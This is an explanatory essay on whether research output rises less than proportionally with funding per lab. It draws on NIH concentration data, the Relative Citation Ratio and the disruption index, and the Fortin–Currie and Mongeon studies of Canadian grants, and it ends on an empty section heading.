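# Diminishing returns to research funding per investigator and per lab

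## The funder's decision and how to read a returns curve

University science depends heavily on grants from government agencies and charities. The principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the funded project and usually runs the lab, spends the money on people, materials and equipment. Diminishing returns to research funding means that each additional dollar given to the same lab adds less output than the one before, whether measured in papers, citations or discoveries, though the lab's total output may still rise. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. The NIH has a budget of $47.5 billion and pays out more than 80% of it as grants, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026).

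Returns matter to a funder because its budget in any one year is fixed. A funder with $1.2 million a year can support one large lab or three labs at $400,000 each, but not both. Lorsch (2015), in *Maximizing the return on taxpayers' investments in fundamental biomedical research*, described his job in similar terms. As director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, he had to get the most science out of more than $2.3 billion a year.

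Many funders have chosen large labs. *Goldilocks Grants* (2017), a blog post on funding policy, cites research by Bloch and Sorensen on their reasons: to build a critical mass of skills in one place, to tie research to social and economic goals, and to support excellence. Small labs are also more vulnerable, since losing one grant may force them to close. The NIH has recently leaned the other way. In *Feedback Sought* (2026), it cited several studies in which output did not rise in proportion to a lab's funding, and it asked for views on limiting the number of grants per PI. It had not decided by August, according to its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026).

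### What a grant pays for

An NIH grant covers direct and indirect costs. Direct costs are those of the project itself, including the research team's salaries, supplies and equipment, according to Undark's *NIH Funding Cuts Don't Just Target Elite Universities* (2025). Indirect costs, or overheads, go to the scientist's institution for expenses that many projects share, such as heating, electricity, libraries and computer support. Each institution negotiates its overhead rate with the government as a percentage of direct costs, so at a rate of 50%, a project with $100,000 of direct costs costs the NIH $150,000. The Trump administration tried to cut overheads sharply in 2025, but lawsuits froze the plan, and the NIH was still paying rates of 50% to 70% at the end of that year, according to RealClearInvestigations' *The Trump Administration's Fight To Fund Scientists* (2025).

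A figure for "funding per lab" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers direct or total costs. In *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, Wahls (2018) uses the rule of thumb that a dollar of direct costs corresponds to about $1.50 of total costs. By that rule, a lab with $400,000 in total costs has roughly $270,000 to spend on its own project.

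An old survey by the National Academies found that life-science research groups averaged 6.5 people besides the PI, from 4.4 in systematic biology to 8.0 in the study of disease mechanisms. Hubel (2009) described the typical biomedical group as a leader and 5 to 20 trainees. Grants often cover part of the PI's pay as well. Donna Ginther, who has studied how lab size affects young scientists' careers, told R&D World that faculty at medical centers must get a significant portion of their salary from grants (*NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*). These faculty have reasons to want a second grant that are unrelated to how well the lab would use it.

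The standard NIH grant for one research project is the R01, which usually lasts four or five years. Biomedical scientists tend to measure labs in R01s, though the amount of an R01 varies. Wahls puts a first one at $200,000 a year in direct costs, or about $300,000 in total. *Gender Disparity in National Institutes of Health Funding Among Surgeon-Scientists* treats two as $750,000 a year. According to an essay in The Cancer Letter, two R01s support seven staff, give or take three.

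The R01 is one type of Research Project Grant (RPG). The official list in NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) includes more than fifty types, from the small R03 and R21 to the large P01. Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021) report in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* that RPGs make up close to 80% of NIH's external research funding and that the average RPG is about $500,000.

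### How concentrated the money is

Wahls reports that in fiscal year 2015, 1% of NIH-funded investigators got 11% of the project-grant dollars, 10% got 40%, and about 19% got half. These percentages exclude scientists who applied and got nothing.

Funding has become more concentrated since the 1990s, though not steadily. Lauer and Roychowdhury, both of the NIH, found that the top 1% of investigators received 8% of RPG money in 1998, 10.8% in 2019 and close to 10% in recent years. They calculate that a difference of two percentage points amounts to about $420 million a year for some 300 people, or 800 average grants. In 2020 median funding was $4.8 million for investigators in the top 1% and $0.4 million for everyone else. Lauer later told Times Higher Education that the top share had, if anything, been falling since 2017, possibly because the NIH had deliberately funded more early-career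 scientists.

For 2025 the NIH has published counts of grants rather than shares of dollars. That year, 10.7% of PIs held three or more RPGs at once, 3.6% held four or more and 1.2% held five or more. Lauer and Roychowdhury's tables imply that about 4% held three or more in 1995 and about 11% in 2020, so the share rose before 2020 and has changed little since. Grant counts are a crude way to find rich labs, because a fifth of the best-funded 1% in 2020 held only one RPG.

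Annual funding figures are also becoming harder to interpret. The NIH used to pay most grants year by year, but an anonymous insider in Moynihan's *Alert* (2025) describes a new policy that requires it to pay many of them in full at the start. A lab with a five-year grant may now show all of that funding in the first year and none in the next four, even if its spending hasn't changed.

None of this shows that the money is in the wrong place. If the top 1% are ten times as good as their colleagues, a funder might want them to have ten times the money. But there is some reason to doubt that merit explains the whole difference in funding. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, cite a study of a funding competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later received more than twice as much money as applicants just below it.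 The two groups can hardly have differed that much in ability at the time of the decision. The money might still have done more good in the winners' labs than anywhere else, but a funder would need to know what a lab does with an extra dollar to settle that.

### Alberts's argument for a limit

The modern debate goes back to "Limits to growth: In biology, small science is good science", an editorial that Bruce Alberts, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, published in the journal *Cell* in 1985. Alberts told Neill (2016), in *A conversation with Bruce Alberts*, that the idea came to him when he visited a friend in Paris and compared the loaves from small bakeries with the factory bread he ate in America. In the editorial's opening, which Moran (2008) reproduces in *Small Science Is Good Science?*, Alberts wrote that giant factories had replaced thousands of corner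 bakeries because they were more efficient. He thought people were wrong to expect the same of biology. The biochemists he most respected ran fairly small labs, with a few notable exceptions.

Alberts's explanation was the leader's limited time. In a passage quoted in *Goldilocks Grants*, he says that as a group grows, its leader has to help more people with job applications, find and account for more money, and settle more organisational matters, which leaves less and less time to think about science or keep up with the literature. Everything else in a lab can double when the grant doubles, but the PI still has the same number of hours. In Wahls's summary, Alberts concluded that each investigator has a finite capacity, that productivity falls once funding exceeds it, and that funders should cap each person's total and use the savings to support more people. He added that very large labs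 train young scientists badly. The good labs he had in mind had ten people or fewer.

The editorial's argument was from experience, which its admirers sometimes forget. Moran, who is sympathetic, immediately cites the sequencing of the human genome as big science that helped all of biology. Alberts later chaired the committee that considered the genome project. He told Neill that its organisers wanted him partly because nobody could accuse the "small science guy" of favouring it. A PI's limited attention does not by itself determine the right size for a lab, because a PI with fifteen people may give each of them little time and still get more done than a PI with five.

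### Average return, marginal return and elasticity

Among the comments under Moran's post is one from an anonymous reader who wanted to see a graph of scientific productivity per lab against grant funding per lab. That graph is a returns curve. Let F be a lab's funding per year and Y its output per year. A simple and common form for the curve is

Y = aF^b

where a stands for how productive the lab is at a given level of funding and b for how sharply the curve bends.

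The average return is total output divided by total funding, Y/F = aF^(b−1). The marginal return is the extra output from one more dollar, which is the slope of the curve, dY/dF = abF^(b−1). The marginal return is therefore always b times the average return. The exponent b is the elasticity, which means that a 1% rise in funding raises output by about b%. If b is 1, output rises in proportion to funding. If b is between 0 and 1, each extra dollar still adds output, but less than the one before. The NIH's remark that output does not rise in proportion to funding is a claim that the elasticity is below 1. It does not imply that big labs produce less than small ones, or that their last dollar produces nothing.

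The numbers here and in the calculations that follow are illustrative; a real b has to come from data on real labs. Suppose b = 0.6 and a lab publishes 8 papers a year on $400,000. Its average return is 2 papers per $100,000, and its marginal return is 0.6 times that, or 1.2 papers per $100,000. A funder who expects another 2 papers from the next $100,000, based on the lab's record, will be disappointed. At $1.2 million the same lab would publish about 15.5 papers, with an average return of 1.3 per $100,000 and a marginal return of about 0.8.

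One can also make the opposite mistake and infer a falling marginal return from a falling average. *Research groups*, a paper in the journal PeerJ on how the size of a group relates to its output, reports no sign of diminishing returns in the number of papers for a given number of PIs. It also attributes much of a group's citations to the PI personally. Imagine a PI who would write 2 papers a year with no staff at all, and whose group adds exactly 1 paper for every $100,000. The marginal return is flat forever. Yet the average return falls from 3 papers per $100,000 in a group on $100,000 to 1.2 in a group on $1 million, simply because the PI's own 2 papers count for less and less of the total. (Spreading the money could still pay in this example, if the extra PIs would have had to leave science without a grant. The gain would come from keeping the PIs, and not from any inefficiency in large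 groups.)

### Splitting a budget

If the funder gives all $1.2 million to one lab, that lab produces a × 1,200,000^0.6 papers. Three equally good labs with $400,000 each produce 3 × a × 400,000^0.6, which is 3^0.4, or about 1.55, times as many. The three labs together therefore produce 24 papers, compared with 15.5 from the single lab. In general, dividing a budget equally among n equally good labs multiplies output by n^(1−b). The gain depends heavily on b. With b = 0.8, the three labs produce only 1.25 times as much as the one, and with b = 1 there is no gain.

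But the labs will not be equally good, since a funder presumably gave money to the best applicant first. Doubling the established lab's grant multiplies its output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so the second $400,000 adds 52% of what the first $400,000 produced, a little over 4 papers in the running example. Giving that second $400,000 to a new lab therefore produces more if the new lab is more than 52% as productive as the established one was on the same amount. If the established lab already has $800,000, the threshold falls to 42%, because 3^0.6 − 2^0.6 is about 0.42.

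I find that people tend to underrate how low this bar is, and also how much it moves.

 With b = 0.8 the newcomer would have to be 74% as productive, and with b = 0.4 only 32%.

Diminishing returns do not imply that every lab should get the same amount. If labs differ, the funder gets the most output by moving money until the marginal return is the same in all of them, and a more productive lab reaches that common level at a higher grant. Under the power law, each lab's best share is proportional to a^(1/(1−b)), where a is the lab's productivity, so with b = 0.6 a lab that is 20% more productive than its neighbour should get about 58% more money. Jeremy Berg, who ran an early NIGMS analysis of productivity, said in Times Higher Education's *Small, medium or large* that some well-funded labs are "impressively productive", and he thought a hard cap on funding unwise for that reason. To allocate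 money this way, though, the funder has to know each lab's a in advance.

### Start-up costs and the best size of grant

Taken literally, the formula n^(1−b) implies that thirty labs beat three, just as three beat one, and that the best policy is to give every scientist in the country a few dollars. It goes wrong because Y = aF^b assumes that a lab produces output from its very first dollar. A real lab needs a bench, a freezer and at least one person before it can produce anything. Wahls likewise supposes that labs with very little money do poorly because they lack a critical mass of staff. Applying for grants also takes time. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which PIs spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the National Science Foundation, another US funder.

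The simplest repair is to add a start-up cost c, the funding that a lab uses up before it produces anything:

Y = a(F − c)^b for F above c, and zero otherwise.

The table below shows the results for the $1.2 million budget when c = $100,000 and b = 0.6. In each column, the output of a single lab is scaled to 1.

| Number of equal labs | Grant per lab | Total output, no start-up cost | Total output, $100,000 start-up cost |
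|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $600,000 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 3 | $400,000 | 1.55 | 1.38 |
| 4 | $300,000 | 1.74 | 1.44 |
| 5 | $240,000 | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| 6 | $200,000 | 2.05 | 1.42 |
| 8 | $150,000 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 12 | $100,000 | 2.70 | 0 |

Splitting now raises total output up to about five labs, then lowers it. The exact optimum is the grant F that maximizes output per dollar, a(F − c)^b / F. Setting the derivative to zero gives bF = F − c, so F = c/(1 − b), which is $250,000 here. The optimal grant is larger when the start-up cost c is higher. It is also larger when the elasticity b is closer to 1, because returns then diminish more slowly as a lab grows.

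Output per dollar falls fairly slowly above the ideal grant of $250,000 and steeply below it. A lab on $400,000 still has about 95% of the best possible output per dollar. A lab on $1.2 million has 69%, and a lab on $125,000, half the ideal grant, does no better. The start-up cost also makes it harder for a new lab to be the better use of the money. An established lab on $400,000 has already paid for its freezer, so a second $400,000 adds 66% of its first output, rather than the 52% it would add if there were no start-up cost, and a new lab has to produce more than that.

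For identical labs, then, the best grant size is the one with the highest average return. It is larger than the size with the highest marginal return, though the two are easy to confuse. In this example the marginal return is highest just above $100,000, where a lab has covered its start-up cost and the next dollar goes straight into research. A funder who set every grant at that size would pay for twelve labs and get almost nothing from them. Larger grants would raise the average return as long as the marginal return exceeds it, and the average peaks where the two are equal.

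Wahls's paper contains this mistake. He describes an NIH plot of marginal return against funding per investigator, notes a peak at about $400,000 in total costs, calls it the "sweet spot", and proposes to support about 10,500 additional investigators at that level. If the plot does show marginal return, and a lab with no grant produces nothing, then the average return is still rising at $400,000 and the most efficient grant is larger. He puts the marginal return at both $200,000 and $800,000 at 25% to 40% of its peak. Joining those points and the peak with straight lines, starting from zero, gives a crude guess of $650,000 to $675,000 for the grant with the best average return. That guess is too crude to base a policy on, but it is more than 60% above $400,000, and at that size the same money would support correspondingly fewer new investigators.

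## Choosing what to count as output

A funder can measure a lab's output in several ways. The same lab can show increasing, diminishing or even negative returns, depending on which measure the funder uses and how it matches papers to funding.

Take an invented lab that holds grant A, worth $300,000 a year, for four years. In years 3 and 4 it also holds grant B, worth another $300,000 a year, so its funding doubles halfway through. It publishes five papers:

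| Paper | Year of publication | RCR | Grants acknowledged | Labs that wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.0 | A | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.0 | A, B, C | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | A, B | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | B | 1 |

The Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) is an NIH citation score that adjusts for a paper's field and age. Grant C belongs to the second lab that worked on paper 3. If we assume for now that a paper appears one year after the lab spends the money on it, papers 1 and 2 come from the two years when the lab had one grant, and papers 3, 4 and 5 come from the two years when it had both.

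### Papers and citations

On a plain count, output rises from 2 papers to 3 when funding doubles, an elasticity of about 0.6. Paper counts are easy to collect, and a funder can get them almost immediately. But paper 5, which hardly anyone cites, counts as much as paper 3, and a PI can raise the count by splitting one study into several papers.

Citations show roughly how much other scientists used a paper. Raw totals favour older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, and fields where authors cite a lot. In *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016) report that NIH-funded papers on neurological function collect fewer citations a year than papers in basic cell biology. Authors also tend to cite what others have already cited. The journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, is a common but poor short cut. In the same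 study, journals with an impact factor of 28 or more published only 11% of the papers with an RCR of 3 or above.

### How the RCR works

For paper 3, with invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

1. Divide the paper's citations by the years since publication, leaving out the calendar year in which it appeared. Paper 3 has 60 citations after five years, or 12 a year.
2. Find its field. Whenever a later paper cites paper 3, add everything else in that later paper's reference list. The result is the co-citation network.
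3. Average the citation rates of the journals that published the papers in the network. With four papers, in journals with rates of 3, 4, 4 and 5, the field rate is 4. (Real networks are much larger, and grow by about 18 papers with each new citation.)
4. Turn the field rate into an expected rate, using a regression on NIH-funded papers from the same year. If the fitted line is 0.6 + 0.6 × field rate, the expected rate is 3.
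5. Divide the actual rate by the expected one: 12/3 = 4.0.

The median NIH-funded paper scores 1.0. According to the NIH, a score of 3.81 puts a paper at the 90th percentile of NIH-funded work and 13.11 at the 99th, so paper 3 is just inside the top tenth.

In *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017) objected to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The numerator, citations per year, tends to fall as a paper ages and gets fewer new citations, which could count against senior scientists. The denominator defines a paper's field too loosely. In the networks they examined, an average of 80% of the papers had been cited alongside the focal paper only once, and most of these were on other topics. The journal rates in step 3 are in effect impact factors, which the RCR was meant to replace. They also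 thought the correction in step 4 was suspiciously large, because the regression slope would be close to 1 if the field rate were a good estimate, but it ranged from 0.50 to 0.78.

The NIH team replied in *Additional support for RCR* (2017). They followed NIH-funded papers from 1991 and found that their scores changed very little from 1992 to 2014. Dropping papers that had been cited alongside the focal paper only once changed field rates by no more than 5%, but it shrank the networks so much that the rates became unstable. These results address the concerns about ageing and stray papers fairly well, but the reply does not discuss the size of the regression correction.

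Ludo Waltman, a specialist in citation measures, raised another objection. According to Bornmann and Haunschild's *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)* (2015), he showed that a new citation from a heavily cited field can lower a paper's RCR. But Hutchins and colleagues found that RCR fell at all for fewer than 2% of some 200,000 papers between 2012 and 2014.

Bornmann and Haunschild also compared the RCR with expert ratings of 16,521 papers and found a correlation of only 0.29. But experts don't agree closely with each other either. In two smaller sets of papers that Hutchins and colleagues used, one reviewer's score correlated with the average of two others at 0.32 and 0.44. The RCR may therefore track expert opinion nearly as well as a single expert does, though that is still weak evidence about any one paper. Its designers wrote that they had not built it to assess the productivity of individual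 researchers or the quality of their science, but a returns curve based on labs' RCRs uses it for something close to both.

### Sum, mean or maximum

A lab has many papers, so the funder must combine their scores. iCite, the NIH's online tool, reports the sum, the mean and the maximum. For the invented lab they disagree:

| Measure | One grant | Both grants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 2 | 3 | +50% |
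| Sum of RCRs | 3.2 | 4.5 | +41% |
| Mean RCR | 1.6 | 1.5 | −6% |
| Highest RCR | 2.0 | 4.0 | +100% |
| Papers with an RCR above 3.81 | 0 | 1 | none to one |

The mean Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) measures the quality of a lab's typical paper, not the amount of output. If a lab doubles its funding and publishes twice as many equally good papers, its mean RCR stays the same, and a funder who divides the mean by dollars will conclude that returns have halved. The sum of the lab's RCRs would double, but the sum treats ten papers with a score of 1 as equal to one paper with a score of 10.

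The highest score, or the single most-cited paper, suits a funder who cares mainly about a lab's best work. But a lab that publishes more papers has more chances of a high score, even if its papers are no better on average. The number of highly cited papers depends on the threshold the funder sets. If paper 3 had scored 3.7, the count would have stayed at zero. Most labs will have few such papers or none, so this measure needs a large sample.

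### Which grant, which lab, which year

If every grant gets full credit for each paper that acknowledges it, grant A has 4 papers, grant B has 3 and grant C has 1, for a total of 8 when the lab published only 5. Splitting each paper equally among its grants gives 2.83, 1.83 and 0.33, which restores the total to 5. Neither method measures the marginal return. With grants A and B together, the lab published only one more paper than it had with grant A alone, but full credit gives grant B three. Some of the papers that acknowledge a second grant would probably have appeared without it.

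Acknowledgements are also unreliable. In *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018) found that acknowledgements were often missing or vague. The researchers instead used detailed spending records from one American university, and credited a paper to a grant if the grant had paid a PhD student or postdoctoral researcher who wrote the paper with the PI. This is better evidence of who did the work, but few funders have such records, and the method misses papers that a grant supported only through equipment.

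Co-authorship between labs raises the same problem. If the invented lab gets half the credit for paper 3, its RCR sum on both grants is 2.5 instead of 4.5. Compared with its sum of 3.2 on one grant, that is a 22% fall instead of a 41% rise. Giving each lab full credit overstates the output of labs that collaborate a lot, and it counts a shared paper twice when the funder adds up its labs. Fractional credit avoids the double counting, but equal shares may be wrong when one lab did most of the work. Fractional credit seems the better default for dividing a fixed budget, since the funder wants the total across all its labs.

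The result also depends on the assumed lag between funding and publication. The one-year lag gave 2 papers before the second grant and 3 after it. With no lag, the funder compares papers from years 1 and 2 with those from years 3 and 4, and output triples from 1 paper to 3. With a two-year lag, output drops from 3 papers to 1. A sample of five papers exaggerates these swings, but even in a larger sample, labs whose funding has just grown will look unproductive if the funder stops counting before their new papers are published.

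Mairesse and colleagues spread each grant's money evenly over its life and counted papers from the year of funding and the two years after it. Their estimates for that sample changed little when they tried other windows. Jeremy Berg's early NIGMS analysis, as they describe it, compared funding from 2006 with papers from 2007 to 2010 and credited the NIH with all of them, including work that other funders helped pay for. Papers also keep appearing after a grant ends. Zheng, Yang and colleagues, in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, allowed for this by scaling down each grant's cost to match the share of its expected papers that had already appeared.

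### The disruption index

An ordinary citation count treats a paper that extends an established idea the same as one that replaces it. The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith devised for patents in 2017, is an attempt to tell the two apart. It sorts later papers into three groups: N_F cite the focal paper and none of its references, N_B cite both, and N_R cite only the references. Then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

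which runs from −1 to 1. The thought is that if later authors cite a paper and no longer bother with the work it built on, the paper has displaced that work. Suppose there are five relevant later papers for paper 3. Three cite only paper 3, one cites both, and one cites only the references. The score is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4.

Leibel and Bornmann (2023) explain in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* that the formula behaves oddly below zero. If five more papers cite paper 3's references but not paper 3 itself, its score falls from 0.4 to 2/10 = 0.2, so it looks less disruptive, as it should. But the same change raises a score of −0.4 to −0.2, which makes that paper look more disruptive.

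Missing data can also produce a perfect score. A paper with no recorded references gets a score of 1 once anyone cites it, because the database cannot link later papers to references it does not contain. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports that 98% of the papers with a score of 1 had no references, and says they explain the well-known finding that science has become less disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding and lists other studies with similar results, including one on car models that uses no citation data. Even if the defence is right about the long-run trend, a funder comparing labs needs reliable scores for individual papers.

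Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that disruption scores measure innovation. They point out that a paper with only three later papers in its network can score 0.33, and that nobody would call it a breakthrough on that evidence. They also reanalysed data from a recent *Science* article and found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of "disruptive" papers, compared with 26.9% for China, possibly because authors in Iraq and Nigeria replace international references with local ones. Their more basic objection is that no accepted theory explains why scientists cite what they do, so a change in citations may not reflect a change in ideas.

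Some variants of the disruption index do better. Leibel and Bornmann singled out one that counts a later paper as citing both the focal paper and its references only if it cites at least five of those references, which filters out casual overlaps. They still concluded that the indices were not ready for evaluating research. A funder could reasonably use the index as a rough check on thousands of papers, but not to set one lab's grant.

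### New topics and clinical use

*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) counts keywords instead of citations. The keywords are standard subject terms that curators at the US National Library of Medicine attach to biomedical papers. A term's score for a given year is its appearances in the next two years divided by its appearances in the four years from the year before to two years after. A term that appears on 2, 3, 10 and 15 papers in those four years scores 25/30, or 0.83, while a term in steady use scores 0.5. The top 5% of terms in each year are "emerging keywords", and a PI's output is the number of them in the PI's papers. A keyword is "highly successful" if ten years later it appears at least ten times as often and on more than 100 papers.

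This measure can catch new work that citation counts miss at first, since novel papers often appear in less prominent journals and take longer to gain notice. But it may also give a lab that joins a fashionable topic in its second year as much credit as the lab that started it.

Citations from clinical articles are closer to a health funder's goal. However, they lag by about seven years in the data of Zheng and colleagues, and a direct count misses basic research that may reach patients through a chain of papers. Counting clinical citations can also change which funding looks more productive. After controlling for differences between projects, Zheng and colleagues found that grants to universities and other outside institutions produced more papers and higher RCRs per dollar than the NIH's own laboratories, but fewer clinical citations per dollar.

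### Whether any of this measures discovery

For funders, papers are a means to an end. Hutchins and colleagues themselves say that funding agencies care mainly about progress on scientific problems, not citation counts. Becker Medical Library's *NIH Grant Support Index (GSI) and Other Metrics* summarises an NIH presentation that lists the longer-term results the agency would like to track, including patents, new treatments, changes in medical practice and better public health. Most of these take many years and involve many labs, so they are hard to trace to one grant.

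An imperfect measure can still give the right curve. If citation counts mismeasure discoveries at random, in the same way for small and large labs, the errors make the curve noisier without changing its shape. Errors that grow with funding do change its shape. Citations will overstate the returns to large grants if scientists cite a famous lab partly because it is famous, and understate them if large labs spend a larger share of their money on data and tools that others use without citing.

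The measure of output also depends on how much more a great paper is worth than a decent one. Summing RCRs means assuming that a paper with twice the score is worth twice as much. If a paper's value instead rises with the square of its score, the invented lab's output goes from 5.4 on one grant to 16.1 on both. Output nearly triples when funding doubles, so the same five papers that showed diminishing returns on the plain sum now show increasing returns. The funder can't tell from citation data which assumption is right, and has to choose one before drawing the curve.

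## Measuring returns to grant size in Canada and elsewhere

A funder who is unsure which measure of output to trust can plot each one against grant size and see whether the curves have similar shapes. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, did this for Canadian university researchers, using the number of papers, total citations, citations to each researcher's most cited paper, and the number of very highly cited papers.

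Canada is a good place to measure returns to grant size because its Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) has traditionally given modest grants to most university scientists. Its success rate was 62% in 2012, compared with 23% in 2010 at the US National Science Foundation, which gives much larger grants. Canadian data therefore include many ordinary researchers with small grants who might have no federal grant in the United States. NSERC is also the main or only source of operating money for many Canadians in basic science, so the grant approximates their lab's budget. According to its review manual, most projects are expected to have normal costs, so a larger grant seldom reflects only more expensive research.

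### Testing the case for large grants

Fortin and Currie fitted the power law Y = aF^b, where Y is a researcher's output and F is funding. Among equally productive researchers, one large grant produces more than two grants half its size only if b is above 1, meaning that output grows proportionally faster than funding. That could happen if people in a big group make each other more productive.

Fortin and Currie studied 374 researchers who won NSERC grants in 2002. They added up each researcher's funding over four years, publications from 2003 to 2006, and citations up to March 2012, excluding self-citations. A paper was "very highly cited" if it was in roughly the top 5% of its discipline. The table gives the fitted values of b, with standard errors in brackets.

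| Measure | Animal biology (126 people) | Chemistry (109) | Ecology and evolution (139) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 (0.14) | 0.84 (0.13) | 0.39 (0.11) |
| Total citations | 0.76 (0.19) | 1.14 (0.21) | 0.73 (0.18) |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 (0.15) | 0.79 (0.18) | 0.58 (0.18) |
| Very highly cited papers | 0.22 (0.12) | 0.22 (0.11) | 0.43 (0.11) |

Eleven of the twelve exponents are below 1 and none is significantly above it, so the results do not support the case for large grants. The case for small grants is also weaker than it looks, because only seven of the exponents are significantly below 1, and none of the three for total citations is. The data are compatible with total citations rising in proportion to funding, in which case a funder would get the same total from a few large grants as from many small ones.

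The results for paper counts also depend on the smallest grants. In animal biology and chemistry, output looked flat for grants below about $25,000 and $16,000 a year respectively. Among researchers above those levels, the exponents for papers were 0.98 and 1.12. Fortin and Currie write that their conclusion holds when they exclude researchers below the threshold. It holds in that large grants still look no better, but small grants no longer have an advantage in these two disciplines.

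Funding explained only 3% to 28% of the variation among researchers, depending on the discipline and the measure. The remaining variation helps a funder who spreads money across more researchers in the hope of one outstanding paper. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect a best paper with 58% more citations than the best paper of one colleague with an average grant. But the same money could fund two such colleagues, and one of them would probably do much better than the other. On average, the better-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the best paper from the pair.

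The pair also produced 20% more very highly cited papers. The exponents in the last row of the table would imply a gain of 48% to 72%, so they look too low, possibly because many researchers have no such papers. Zero has no logarithm, so the fit has to be adjusted for these researchers, and the usual adjustments flatten the slope.

### Second grants and bigger grants

Some of the 374 researchers also had funding from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, whose grants are typically much larger than NSERC's. Fortin and Currie counted all of a researcher's papers, regardless of who funded them, so their count would have included any additional papers the health grants produced. For a given amount of NSERC funding, researchers with health grants did not score significantly higher on any measure. Neither did those with grants from Quebec's provincial council or from the federal fund for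 equipment and buildings.

Fortin and Currie concluded that Canada should stop letting researchers hold grants from more than one council. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. They compared between 109 and 139 people in each discipline, only some of whom held a second grant, and so small a comparison can easily miss a moderate benefit. Health research may also cost more per paper.

They also followed the same researchers into a second four-year period. On average, those whose NSERC funding increased did not publish more than before. Differences in talent cannot easily explain this result, because each researcher is compared with his or her own past. The best predictor of a researcher's impact from 2007 to 2010 was that person's impact from 2003 to 2006.

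All the grants in the NSERC data are far below $700,000 a year, the point at which output levels off according to an early NIH analysis. The data also omit money from industry, charities and other sources. Fortin and Currie argue that researchers who do well at NSERC probably do well elsewhere too, in which case returns diminish more sharply than their curve shows.

### All the researchers in Quebec

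Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, filled much of the second gap. They used a Quebec government database that records grants from more than 900 organisations, worth C$8.1 billion between 1998 and 2012. Their sample was all 12,720 university researchers in the province outside the arts and humanities, about a fifth of whom had no grant. They divided each grant equally among its applicants and compared each researcher's annual funding with annual output from 2000 to 2013.

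They fitted the same power law twice, first to everyone and then without statistical outliers. Each cell below gives the two exponents in that order. Top-cited papers are the most cited 10% in their sub-discipline.

| Field | Papers | Average citation score per paper | Top-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.87 | 0.24 / 1.22 |
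| Social sciences | 0.19 / 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.72 | 0.08 / 0.38 |

When everyone is included, returns diminish steeply in every field. But in natural sciences and engineering, excluding 60 of the 3,142 people nearly triples the exponent for papers and changes the estimated returns in top-cited papers from diminishing to increasing. Funders should be wary of an exponent that depends this much on 2% of the sample.

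The low figures are probably due largely to the researchers without grants. A fit that includes them has to replace their zero funding with some small sum, which the paper does not report. If the sum were $1, a researcher on $50,000 would count as having 50,000 times as much funding as an unfunded colleague. Publishing ten times as many papers as that colleague would give an exponent of only 0.21. Such an exponent is little guide to the difference between a medium-sized grant and a large one.

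The higher figures are also suspect. The average citation score is a mean, like the mean RCR, so an exponent below 1 for it does not indicate diminishing returns. Any exponent above zero means that better-funded researchers published better-cited papers as well as more of them. A researcher's total citations, adjusted for field and year, equal the number of papers multiplied by the average score, so the exponent for the total is roughly the sum of the other two. In natural sciences and engineering, with outliers excluded, that sum is about 1.8. This implies that doubling a researcher's funding would more than triple their citations, which is hard to believe.

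In the same paper, Mongeon and colleagues made a simpler and more informative comparison between the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, whom they had removed as outliers, and the rest. The last column shows papers divided by funding.

| Field | Share of the field's money | Funding, compared with the rest | Papers, compared with the average colleague | Papers per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
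| Health | 13% | 27 times | 6 times | 22% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 22% | 40 times | 5 times | 13% |
| Social sciences | 14% | 32 times | 19 times | 59% |

The top 20 did not make up the difference in quality. Their citation rates were 1.68 times the average in health, 1.15 times the average in social sciences, and slightly below average in natural sciences and engineering.

However, the best-funded researchers may not spend all the money attributed to them. Mongeon and colleagues looked up the top 20 and found that most were older researchers with important administrative jobs. In natural sciences and engineering, many were deans and heads of department. Such people may lend their names to an application while their co-applicants do the research. If so, splitting each grant equally attributes money to them that others spent, which makes returns at the top look worse than they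 are.

Mongeon and colleagues also removed outliers and drew smoothed curves through the data, which don't assume a power law. In health and social sciences, most measures rose quickly up to about C$50,000 a year and more slowly after that, and in health they kept rising across the whole range. In natural sciences and engineering, the curves bent a second time at about C$300,000 a year, and output fell beyond that point.

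### What the investigator gains and what the funder gains

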